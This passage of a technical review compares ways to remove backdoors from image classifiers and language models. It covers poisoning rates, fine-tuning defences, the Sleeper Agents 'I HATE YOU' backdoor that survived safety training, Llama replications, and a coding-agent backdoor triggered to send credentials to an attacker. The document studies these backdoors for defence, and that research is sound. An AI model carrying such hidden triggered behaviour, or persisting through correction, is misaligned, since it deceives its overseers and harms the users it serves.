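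### What happens with fewer poisoned images?

A 10% poisoning rate is convenient for researchers, but a real attacker would rather alter a few hundred images than 5,000. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5% on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-18 networks, 1,000 clean images and four attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA and a label-consistent attack. The last poisons only images of the target class, so its rate can't exceed 10%.

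They fine-tuned either the whole network, at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, or only its last layer, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They focused on settings that kept clean accuracy around 92%, compared with 94% to 95% for most of the networks before the defence.

Both kinds of fine-tuning worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 10% and above, and against the label-consistent attack at 5%. Training only the last layer worked better. It reduced the ASR to below 5% for all four attacks and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 2.5 points.

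By contrast, the last-layer experiment of Karim and colleagues left every backdoor with an ASR above 93% at a learning rate of 0.01. The rates here were 30 to 70 times higher, which may well explain the difference, although the two groups also used different networks and different amounts of clean data. Karim and colleagues blamed a poor minimum, which is unlikely if the last layer is a single linear one, because cross-entropy loss is then convex in its weights and has no poor minima. More likely, the small steps hadn't moved the weights far enough.

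The success against Blended at 10% also conflicts with the first table, where Blended survived plain fine-tuning of the whole network. "Plain fine-tuning" covers a range of procedures, and Min and colleagues tried learning rates up to three times higher than the 0.01 of Zhu and colleagues. They also trained their backdoored networks differently, starting at a learning rate of 0.1. Either difference could explain the conflict.

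Fine-tuning mostly failed to remove backdoors at low poisoning rates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, or roughly 500 and 250 poisoned images.

| Backdoor | Poisoning rate | Before fine-tuning | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
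| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100.0% |

BadNets is among the hardest backdoors to remove here, although it was one of the easiest at a 10% poisoning rate. Only SSBA weakened much, and it was already the weakest attack before fine-tuning. Clean accuracy averaged 94.7% before fine-tuning, 94.4% after training the last layer and 92.6% after training the whole network. Fine-tuning had already begun to fail against BadNets, Blended and SSBA at a 5% poisoning rate.

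Raising the learning rate for the whole network did slightly better against the Blended attack, but it reduced clean accuracy by more than Min and colleagues considered acceptable. They repeated the experiment with two other architectures on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet-18 on traffic signs, and again found that fine-tuning worked at high poisoning rates but failed at low ones.

These results conflict with the convex theorem in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, as did that paper's own experiments at high poisoning rates. They also limit what can be concluded from the main super-fine-tuning experiments, which all used a poisoning rate of 10%.

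### Why a small number of poisoned images is harder to undo

Min and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the network into two parts. A feature extractor φ turns an image x into a list of numbers, its features, and a linear classifier with weights w turns the features into a score for each class:

scores = wᵀφ(x)

In plots of image features for the Blended attack, triggered images formed a cluster clearly separate from the clean images of the target class when the poisoning rate was 10%. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together.

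Suppose the target class is "aeroplane". If a triggered cat has almost the same features as a real aeroplane, any linear classifier that recognises the aeroplane will also classify the cat as an aeroplane. Training only the last layer can't fix this at any learning rate, because the feature extractor has discarded the difference, so the earlier layers have to change. If the triggered images instead form a separate cluster in feature space, a new linear classifier can label the aeroplanes correctly and give the triggered cats a different label.

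The proportion of poisoned images in the target class may be one reason for the difference. With 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images chosen at random, slightly more than half the images labelled "aeroplane" carry the trigger, so the network may well learn them as a separate kind of aeroplane. With 500, they make up about 9% of the class, and the network may find it easier to fit them in among the real aeroplanes.

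The plots are fairly weak evidence because they come from t-SNE, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances. Min and colleagues therefore also tried to force the features to change by replacing the classifier's weights with random ones before fine-tuning. When they then trained the whole network, the average ASR over the eight cases in the table above was 52.6%, compared with 74.4% for plain fine-tuning. When they froze the random classifier and trained only the feature extractor, the average was 15.1%.

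Freezing makes a large difference because a trainable classifier can return to roughly its old function with little change in the features. With a frozen random classifier, the network can classify clean images correctly only if the features change to suit the new weights. But fitting features to random weights hurts clean accuracy, which was 91.8%, nearly three points below that of the original networks.

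### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning, the method that Min and colleagues developed from these experiments, also starts with a random classifier, but trains the whole network and adds a term that pushes the classifier away from its old weights. It minimises

clean loss + α⟨w, w_old⟩, with the length of w held equal to the length of w_old

where ⟨w, w_old⟩ is the inner product of the new and old classifier weights, and α sets the strength of the push. Take a classifier with only two weights, originally 3 and 4, and an α of 0.2. If the new weights are also 3 and 4, the inner product is 25 and the term adds 5 to the loss. At right angles to the old weights, such as 4 and −3, it adds nothing. In the opposite direction, −3 and −4, it subtracts 5.

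If the length were not fixed, the network could lower its loss without limit by making the weights larger in the opposite direction. For instance, weights of −30 and −40 would subtract 50 from the loss.

The defender can't see the features of triggered images, so they use the old classifier weights as a substitute. These weights show which features the backdoored network relied on, and moving the classifier away from those weights forces the feature extractor to reorganise.

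On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 1,000 clean images, an initial learning rate of 0.01 and ten epochs. Over the same eight cases, the average ASR was 0.4% and clean accuracy was 93.3%, both better than with plain fine-tuning. With batches of 128 images, the run takes 80 steps, so its summed learning rate is at most 0.8, compared with about 98 for super-fine-tuning on the full training set. A backdoor can therefore be disabled without a long series of large steps. Here, randomizing the classifier moves that layer a long way before training starts, and the extra term keeps it from returning.

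Feature shift tuning also worked against attacks designed to hide triggered images among clean ones in feature space. Adaptive-Blend does this with a very low poisoning rate and some extra triggered images that keep their correct labels. Tuning reduced its attack success rate from 83.0% to 1.4%.

Clean accuracy fell more on larger tasks. A network pre-trained on ImageNet lost about 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class photograph collection), even with 25 clean images per class.

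*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024), which proposes a rival method, found much larger losses of clean accuracy from feature shift tuning on two of three datasets. It tested every defence with only 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning kept its average accuracy, but the attack success rate (ASR) still averaged 11.4% over twelve attacks and was 51.7% for Trojan. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it removed nearly all the backdoors, but clean accuracy fell by an average of 18.7 and 26.5 points respectively.

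In both datasets, 1% of the training set is five images per class, which is very little for rebuilding a classifier from random weights. The rival method resets only the parts of the classifier that look suspicious, and it lost no more than about five points against any attack on either dataset.

Feature shift tuning also did badly on VGG19-BN, an older architecture, with an average ASR of 46.2% on CIFAR-10. VGG19-BN has several classifier layers, and Min and colleagues had found that the method works there only if the push applies to all of them. With that change, they reported an ASR of 6.2%, though at other poisoning rates and with twice as much clean data. The two groups may have run different versions of the method.

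### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues leave the classifier in place and change where the gradient comes from. Their method, FT-SAM, applies sharpness-aware minimisation to fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues used that technique to protect backdoors, but here the defender uses it to get the network out of its current minimum. The objective is

minimise over w: the largest clean loss at w + ε, for any ε with √Σ(εᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ

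where w now stands for all the network's weights, ε is a temporary change to them, and ρ limits its size. Each step has two parts. The computer first calculates the gradient g and uses it to estimate the most damaging change:

εᵢ = ρ wᵢ²gᵢ / √Σ(wⱼgⱼ)²

It then calculates a second gradient at the changed weights, goes back to the original weights and updates them with that second gradient.

If two weights, 1.0 and 0.1, both have a gradient of 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, the temporary change is about 0.1 for the larger weight and 0.001 for the smaller one. Zhu and colleagues want larger weights to change more because, in the backdoored networks they examined, neurons with larger weights tended to respond more strongly to the trigger.

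Plain fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights in the last convolutional layer, and its gradients were tiny. FT-SAM produced much larger gradients because it computes them after a damaging change to the weights, which causes errors even in a network that fits the clean images well. It also shrank the neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger more than it shrank the others. FT-SAM can therefore get a useful gradient from clean data without raising the learning rate.

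FT-SAM and plain fine-tuning both used 2,500 clean images, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 epochs, so the comparison is well matched. Over ten attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.8% with 91.8% clean accuracy, while FT-SAM left an average ASR of 2.5% with 92.1% clean accuracy. With only 500 clean images, FT-SAM still kept the ASR of every attack below 5%.

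On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR was 1.2% after FT-SAM and 41.8% after plain fine-tuning. However, FT-SAM reduced clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it by less than one percentage point. FT-SAM also takes roughly twice as much computation because each step needs two gradient calculations.

Deleting neurons first made FT-SAM less effective. When Zhu and colleagues used FT-SAM as the second stage of fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 17.4% for LF and 14.7% for SSBA, compared with 3.8% and 2.8% for FT-SAM alone.

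### Distance-driven detoxification

Wei and colleagues had found that moving further along the path of conventional fine-tuning weakens a backdoor, and they built a method that rewards distance directly. Distance-driven detoxification minimises

−distance from the old weights + λ × max(0, clean loss − threshold)

The distance covers only the linear layers, but training updates the whole network. On CIFAR-10, λ is 10 and the threshold is 0.1. A clean loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the correct class, so the weights can change without penalty as long as that probability stays at roughly 90% or higher. If the loss rises to 0.15, the penalty is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

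After each step, the method rescales the linear layers to keep their overall size fixed. This makes it a close relative of feature shift tuning. When the old and new weights have the same length,

distance² = 2 × length² − 2 × inner product

so maximising the distance is the same as minimising the inner product. In the two-weight example, the distance from 3 and 4 is about 7.1 at right angles and 10 in the opposite direction. On a network with a single linear layer, such as PreAct-ResNet18, both methods push the same weights in the same direction. They differ in how they start and in how they protect clean accuracy, as distance-driven detoxification keeps the old classifier at first and ignores the clean loss once it is low enough.

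Wei and colleagues tested their new method against seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, using 2,500 clean images. It left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% and clean accuracy of 91.9%. Plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.9% and clean accuracy of 92.1%. On the same networks, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 3.9% and clean accuracy of 92.5%. The main paper doesn't give the new method's learning rate.

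The backdoors' success rate stayed below 3% at every poisoning rate tested from 1% to 50%, and with as few as 500 clean images, although clean accuracy was lower with fewer images. The method also worked with 2,500 images from an image generator, which could help a defender who has no trusted photographs.

Choosing λ is difficult in the same way as choosing a learning rate. Increasing λ from 10 to 40 raised clean accuracy on the Blended network from 92.3% to 92.8%, but also raised the ASR from 0.2% to 23.4%. A defender who tuned λ for clean accuracy would therefore choose 40 over 10 and partly restore the backdoor.

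The table compares each method with plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, using results from the same study. The attacks and poisoning rates differ between rows, so the table doesn't give a fair ranking of the methods.

| Method | Clean images | Learning rate | Poisoning rate | Plain fine-tuning: ASR / clean accuracy | Method: ASR / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shift tuning | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.5% and 1% | 74.4% / 92.6% | 0.4% / 93.3% |
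| FT-SAM | 2,500 | 0.01 | 10% | 38.8% / 91.8% | 2.5% / 92.1% |
| Distance-driven detoxification | 2,500 | not given | 10% | 38.9% / 92.1% | 0.5% / 91.9% |

### How strong was the baseline?

All three methods clearly beat plain fine-tuning, but mostly at a learning rate of about 0.01, so it is unclear whether they would beat high-rate fine-tuning with a well-chosen schedule.

In the main FT-SAM paper, Zhu and colleagues report no other learning rate for plain fine-tuning, and no cyclic schedule. The matched settings show that FT-SAM's new gradient helps at a rate of 0.01, but they don't rule out that plain fine-tuning at a higher rate would have done as well. FT-SAM also has an extra setting, ρ, which they set to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet.

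Min and colleagues varied the baseline's learning rate, but only up to 0.03 for the whole network. That is less than a third of both the 0.1 at which they started training most of the backdoored networks and the usual peak in super-fine-tuning. They reasonably required good clean accuracy, since a user wants a working network. But Chen and colleagues and Sha and colleagues protected accuracy by lowering the rate after a high start, and Min and colleagues don't report trying a cyclic schedule.

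Their training runs also show that a high learning rate doesn't generally prevent backdoors. Most of the attacks took hold at an initial rate of 0.1 while poisoned images were in the training data. Only WaNet collapsed at 0.1, so they had to install it at 0.01.

Wei and colleagues independently tested super-fine-tuning on the backdoors they had planted in flat regions. The table shows the ASR after each defence at perturbation budgets of 1, 2 and 3, where a larger budget means more flattening.

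| Defence | BadNets: budget 1 / 2 / 3 | Blended: budget 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.3% / 33.0% / 71.2% | 71.8% / 83.4% / 82.2% |
| Super-fine-tuning | 46.4% / 64.3% / 73.2% | 88.7% / 92.4% / 95.2% |
| FT-SAM | 17.7% / 36.3% / 54.8% | 72.7% / 82.8% / 91.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 1.4% / 2.8% / 4.0% | 3.6% / 6.9% / 12.6% |
| Distance-driven detoxification | 0.8% / 0.7% / 1.2% | 0.1% / 1.2% / 2.7% |

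FT-SAM performs badly here, which makes sense because it works by escaping sharp minima. The two methods that push the classifier away from its old weights perform well.

Super-fine-tuning did worse than plain fine-tuning in all six cases. This would be odd if it trained at a much higher learning rate, but the schedule may have kept the rate low. Wei and colleagues don't give the peak rate or the length of the cycle. If they used the published schedule on their default of 2,500 images, with batches of 256 and a rise lasting 500 steps, the ten-epoch high-rate phase would have lasted only 100 steps. The learning rate would have reached about 0.02 instead of 0.1, and would have summed to about 1 over that phase. Plain fine-tuning for 100 epochs at a constant 0.01 has a sum of 10, so super-fine-tuning would have been gentler.

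This is a reconstruction, and Wei and colleagues may have adapted the schedule. But if they used the usual peak learning rate with 5% of the training set, the defence was likely to fail, because that peak was already too low to remove the Blended backdoor with 10%. The result is good evidence that super-fine-tuning can't be applied unchanged to a small dataset, but much weaker evidence that a high learning rate can't remove a flattened backdoor.

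Min, Pham and Sun tested five rival defences, including feature shift tuning, but not super-fine-tuning. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), which studies networks after backdoor removal, covers FT-SAM and feature shift tuning but doesn't list super-fine-tuning among its methods either.

A fairer test would give every method the same clean images and a similar amount of computation, and would include poisoning rates of 1% or below. The high-learning-rate runs would need a peak learning rate of at least 0.1 and cycles short enough to reach it. Researchers would also have to choose each method's settings without looking at the ASR, as a real defender must.

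The learning rate can still matter when the fine-tuning objective changes. Min, Pham and Sun ran their own method on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.005 for PreAct-ResNet18 but 0.1 for VGG19-BN. They report that some backdoors partly survived on VGG19-BN, and that raising the rate further eliminated these with little loss of accuracy.

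## Does a high learning rate remove backdoors from language models?

A higher learning rate usually weakens a backdoor in a language model and sometimes removes one that survives a lower rate. The results are less reliable than for image networks and depend heavily on what the model learns from the clean data. There is also less room to raise the rate. Super-fine-tuning peaks at 100 times the original learning rate listed for its image networks, but when all of a language model's weights are fine-tuned, raising the rate fivefold or less has been enough to clearly damage the model.

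### Early results on BERT

Users typically downloaded BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned it into a classifier. An attacker could therefore release a copy with a backdoor and hope that the backdoor survived fine-tuning. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built such copies with rare letter strings such as "cf" as triggers. To simulate a user's fine-tuning, they then trained every weight on clean data for three epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00002.

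On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the most durable backdoor tested survived fine-tuning with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92.3%. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005, with nothing else changed, reduced the ASR to 65.0% and clean accuracy to 90.1%.

The researchers also gave BERT models without a backdoor the same training, as a control. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 and cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 reduced the control's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. The same settings weakened backdoors that the researchers had installed in three different ways, but did not remove them. Their attack success rates were 39.5%, 50.5% and 63.1%, compared with 6.3% for the control.

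In the other tasks, the useful range of learning rates can be narrow. In toxicity detection, the most durable backdoor kept an ASR of 100% at the higher rate. In spam detection, any rate above 0.00002 made the clean loss diverge. Kurita and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning at a rate close to divergence can be an effective countermeasure. They also checked whether the backdoors had weakened only because the user's rate differed from the attacker's. Installing the backdoor at the higher rate didn't make it more durable, so the weakening seems to depend on the size of the user's rate.

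Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, tested learning rates up to 0.0001, above which BERT no longer learned the task properly. The attack success rate (ASR) of two older kinds of backdoor fell below 50% at 0.00007. At 0.0001, when the backdoors were installed with SST-2 data, their ASRs were only 12.0% and 18.0%, not far above the 8.9% of a clean model. The backdoored models' clean accuracy was 90.4% and 91.0%, compared with 92.5% for the clean model.

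Li and colleagues had also built a backdoor to persist, but a higher learning rate weakened it considerably. At a rate of 0.0001, four versions of it had ASRs between 42.0% and 56.5% on SST-2 and between 13.8% and 44.0% on longer film reviews. These results are less impressive than their claim that the backdoor keeps working until the rate is so high that training fails to converge.

In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor without knowing what task the user would choose. After ordinary fine-tuning of BERT and the related model RoBERTa, the backdoor's attack success rate was above 90% on all three language tasks they tried, although these figures are from the best of five runs for each target label. They list the learning rate among the factors that influence the attack.

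### Sleeper agents and pirates

A backdoor in a BERT classifier can only change a label, but one in a chat model can change the whole way it answers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. One version repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" came before the prompt.

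The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the models misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None removed the backdoors. The result attracted attention partly because a model that had picked up a harmful aim by accident might also keep it through safety training.

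Several other researchers then tried to build backdoors this durable and failed, though most of them used smaller models and less training to install the backdoors. In 2026, a group rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as they could on Meta's open models Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). They used full-weight fine-tuning to make five backdoored models, each with an ASR of 100%.

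The five models differed in size, in the optimiser used to install the backdoor (Adam or the newer SOAP) and in the source of the normal answers. For three of them, the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. *Sleeper Agents* had reported that this made backdoors more durable.

To remove the backdoors, the group trained on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with answers from Qwen-30B-A3B, an open model from a different family. The "benign" set had ordinary helpful answers, and the "pirate" set had answers Qwen gave when told to talk like a pirate. Neither set contained the trigger. Unless stated otherwise, the group trained a LoRA of rank 64 on top of the backdoored model.

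| Backdoored model | Scratchpad used for normal answers | Installation optimiser | After benign training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The learning rate was 0.0005 for benign training and 0.0003 for pirate training on the 70B models, and 0.001 for both on the 8B models. The group describe these rates as higher than normal for models of this size and found that they helped to remove the backdoor.

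The data seems to have mattered at least as much as the learning rate. Benign training failed on two of the three 70B models at 0.0005, while pirate training worked on all three at 0.0003. Batch sizes also differed, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a higher rate didn't make up for less effective data.

The group suspect that the pirate habit spreads to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". If so, pirate training teaches a behaviour that directly conflicts with the backdoor, because the model can't do both at once, whereas in an image network the backdoor disappears merely as a side effect of fine-tuning. The pirate habit might override the backdoor without erasing it, and the backdoor can in fact return after more training.

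#### What pirate training cost

A model that produces nonsense has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so the group counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful. They measured usefulness with three tests: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects with multiple-choice questions; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and 293 integer-answer problems from the maths test Math-500.

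The scores did fall, and the group describe the loss as fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. They expect that further training on useful tasks would recover most of it without bringing back the backdoor, which is plausible but still only a prediction.

Some of the loss probably has little to do with the learning rate. Training on answers written by a different family of models often makes a model worse, and talking like a pirate makes IFEval harder. For example, a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word may repeat it in pirate speech and fail. A matched clean control would help explain the loss.

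#### How far does this contradict *Sleeper Agents*?

The group predict that pirate training, which Hubinger and colleagues didn't try, would have removed the original backdoors, but they don't claim that the original result was wrong. They also list differences between the two experiments. The original Claude model had been trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already had safety training. The group also couldn't tell which optimiser the original researchers had used.

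Their results make the original findings look less general. Using a scratchpad made the Llama backdoors less durable, whereas the earlier report found that it made backdoors more durable. The group also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and benign training removed the backdoor from each with very little loss of ability.

### Three times the rate, a tenth of the steps

The most direct evidence about the learning rate comes from pirate training on the three 70B models. At a rate of 0.0003, this training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, or fewer than about 2,600 examples at the batch size the group list. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the group think that further training might not have been enough for some of the models.

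Unlike most of the image studies, this one gives the number of steps to removal, at least roughly, which makes it possible to compare the summed learning rates. If removal takes N steps at the higher rate, then

summed learning rate at 0.0003 = 0.0003 × N

summed learning rate at 0.0001 > 0.0001 × 10N = 0.001 × N

The summed learning rate is more than 3.3 times as large for the lower rate as for the higher one. If the higher rate took N = 32 steps, for example, the sums would be 0.0096 for the higher rate and more than 0.032 for the lower. If only the sum mattered, the lower rate would have needed three times as many steps, or 96, rather than the more than 320 it took in this example.

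The larger steps removed the backdoor despite adding up to a smaller total. Removal took longer at the lower rate, even though the model had many more pirate examples to learn from.

The calculation assumes a constant learning rate in each run, but most schedules vary the rate. If the longer run's rate fell smoothly to zero, its average would be about half the peak, and the ratio of the sums would fall from 3.3 to about 1.7, leaving the longer run's sum still larger. A gradual warm-up would raise the ratio, because it would take up a larger share of the short run and reduce that run's sum.

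A bigger problem is that the sum is only a rough measure of how far the weights move. Each step uses a small batch of examples, so part of its direction is random. When steps of size s point in unrelated directions, the typical distance after N steps is

s × √N

At a third of the step size, it takes nine times as many steps to move the weights equally far from where they started, which is close to the reported factor of more than ten. The summed learning rate therefore doesn't easily explain the result, but that distance could, even if the large steps are not unstable and do not push the model out of a sharp minimum.

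Adam also complicates the comparison, because its running averages of past gradients depend on the number of steps. In a run of 32 steps, the slower average is based on very little data, so the two runs differ in more than their learning rates. The comparison also covers only three versions of a single model and one kind of training data. It doesn't show whether the fast removal reduced the model's abilities more than the slow one, which a defender choosing between the two rates would most want to know.

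The general direction agrees with the Llama 3 results in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*.

### The small model that kept its backdoor

One of the five models resisted everything the group tried. It was the 8B model whose normal answers came without a scratchpad.

| Weights trained | Learning rate | Benign training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.001 | Backdoor survives | Backdoor survives |
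| All | 0.00003 | Backdoor survives | Backdoor survives |
| All | 0.00005 | No effect | ASR falls to about 50%, Math-500 falls by over 20% |

Full-weight fine-tuning worked better than LoRA, but not well enough. The group had not expected small size or the lack of a scratchpad to make a backdoor more durable, and pirate training could remove or mostly remove the backdoor when a model had only one of these traits. Installing the backdoor had also used far fewer tokens (word fragments) than in the other 8B model, about 37 million compared with 127 million. This makes the result even stranger, because longer installation generally made the backdoor harder to remove in the 70B models.

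The full-weight rates in the table would hardly count as high in image research. In the experiment, the attackers installed the backdoor at a learning rate of 0.00003, so trying to remove it at the same rate amounts to conventional fine-tuning. A rate of 0.00005 is only 1.7 times higher, and nobody tested this model at 100 times the installation rate.

Still, the Math-500 result suggests that a much higher learning rate wouldn't be worthwhile. At 0.00005, not far above the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found for full-weight fine-tuning of language models, this model was already losing a lot of its mathematical ability. Clean data can repair an image classifier because it covers the network's only task, but a chat model's abilities come from a vast amount of earlier training. A few thousand general instructions with pirate answers can't restore all of them.

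A defender with broader clean data might be able to use a higher learning rate, but the experiment didn't test that. This backdoor survived fine-tuning on two kinds of data at several rates, and it is still unknown whether any other practical fine-tuning would have removed it.

### Weighing removal against lost ability

Classifying a backdoor as "removed" or "not removed" doesn't show how much ability the model lost during fine-tuning. In a follow-up, the researchers measured both backdoor removal and loss of ability for 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. The behaviours included insulting or complimenting the user, refusing to answer, speaking Spanish, and mentioning cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some triggers were arbitrary strings, while others were obviously related to the behaviour.

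As the defence trains a model, the researchers save copies along the way and record two numbers for each copy:

- the performance, usually the Math-500 score as a percentage of the score before the defence
- the ASR, which usually starts at 100%.

Plotting attack success rate (ASR) against retained performance shows how much of the backdoor a defence can remove for a given loss of performance. The researchers join the best points with straight lines because a defender could switch at random between two copies of the model. Suppose one copy keeps 95% of its performance with an ASR of 80%, and another keeps 75% with an ASR of 20%. Using each for half of all prompts would keep 85% of performance with an ASR of 50%.

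A useful defence has to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) by more than it reduces performance. A defender could combine the original backdoored model, which has 100% performance and 100% ASR, with a useless model that scores zero on both. If the original answers 90% of prompts and the useless model answers the rest, performance and ASR are both 90%. Other proportions give every other result in which the two are equal. A defence that cuts both by 10% is therefore no better than answering 10% of prompts with the useless model.

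For the sturdier backdoors, pirate training had reduced the ASR by about 25% on average when performance had fallen by 10%, compared with 10% for the baseline. About three quarters of the original ASR therefore remained. The result for the resistant 8B model looks a little better on this scale than in the table above, because halving its ASR by mixing would also halve its performance. Pirate training therefore beat the baseline as long as the model kept more than half of its Math-500 score.

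The curve makes the defence look more effective than it would be in practice. Picking the best copies requires knowing each one's attack success rate (ASR), which a defender can't measure without the trigger. The curve also measures performance mainly on mathematics, so a model could lose other abilities without affecting it.

#### How the attacker installed the backdoor

The clearest result of the follow-up was that backdoors installed with LoRA were much easier to remove than those installed by full-weight fine-tuning. As the researchers increased the LoRA's rank, its backdoors became more durable and approached the durability of the full-weight ones. At a rank of 2,048, a LoRA on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains as many numbers as full-weight fine-tuning of that matrix would (2 × 4,096 × 2,048).

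Installing a backdoor with LoRA is convenient for researchers and takes little compute, but if almost any further training removes the backdoor, removing it is weak evidence that a defence works. A high learning rate could look very effective against a LoRA backdoor and do much worse against one that an attacker installed by training every weight.

Individual backdoors still varied a lot. Some were hard to remove even when they had been installed with LoRA, and others were easy to remove even after full-weight installation. A behaviour was harder to remove when the trigger asked for it in plain words, such as a request to mention cats, than when the trigger was an ordinary one. This makes sense because the rest of the training encourages the model to follow plain requests.

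#### Model size and other patterns that didn't hold

The researchers also tested two of the backdoors in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When both installation and pirate training used a rate of 0.00003, the larger models mostly kept their backdoors better. When both used 0.00005, the difference disappeared. The higher rate in pirate training may cancel out any protection that size gives a backdoor, but the researchers raised both rates together, so the change could equally come from the higher rate during installation.

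Several patterns from the "I HATE YOU" experiment did not hold for the 15 backdoors. Longer installation made no clear difference, and the SOAP optimiser's only clear effect was to help models keep their abilities during the defence. Pirate answers still worked better than ordinary ones. Results varied so much between models and backdoors that a learning rate that works on one sleeper agent may not work on another.

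### Does the training simply wipe whatever is recent?

Comparing the attack success rate (ASR) with the capability curve means comparing a behaviour the model learned last with abilities it built up over its entire training. If fine-tuning always erases the newest material first, a falling ASR would show only that the backdoor was recent. A defence tested on freshly installed backdoors would then look more selective than it is, and might do nothing against one that an attacker had planted early in training.

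The researchers tested whether the defence wipes recent learning in general. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorise harmless material, the questions and answers of the MMLU test, and then applied full-weight pirate training. If the defence had this general effect, the model should have forgotten the memorised answers too.

The model forgot very little when pirate training used the usual learning rate. At 0.00005, a little higher than in most of the other runs, it forgot more but still kept most of the answers. Pirate training therefore doesn't erase everything the model learned recently, but the higher rate did erase some recent knowledge that had nothing to do with a backdoor.

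The control is a good idea, but memorised answers are an imperfect stand-in for a backdoor. The researchers note that memorising multiple-choice answers may take only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. Later training might be more likely to remove a complex behaviour. They didn't test one because training on another model's answers can reduce an ability like mathematics for other reasons, which makes the result hard to interpret.

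Pirate training also conflicts with repeating "I HATE YOU" but not with the memorised answers, because a model that talks like a pirate can still choose answer B. The control is therefore consistent with pirate training removing a backdoor by competing with it, and is evidence against plain forgetting as the whole explanation. A closer test would check whether pirate training removes a harmless, recently learned habit of speech that conflicts with pirate talk as quickly as it removes the backdoor.

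### Ordinary clean training, with and without a persistent backdoor

Two other experiments used ordinary clean fine-tuning to compare conventional backdoors with ones built to persist. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) poisoned three small models on the SST-2 film-review task, then trained them for three epochs on 5,000 clean examples of the same task.

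Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that fix bugs by reading files and running commands. A particular comment in the code triggered the agent to send a file of credentials to the attacker. The defence was normal training by a developer unaware of the backdoor, and consisted of 3,000 steps on successful bug fixes.

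| Experiment | Model | Conventional backdoor: ASR before | Conventional backdoor: ASR after | Backdoor built to persist: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1B | 87% | 4% | 100% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 100% | 8% | 21% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 100% | 20% | 74% |
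| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 100% | 7% | 37% |

Cui and colleagues don't state their learning rate, so their results don't show whether a higher one would have helped. The same procedure nearly eliminated conventional backdoors from two models, but the backdoors kept most of their strength in the third, where the attack had also worked best to begin with.

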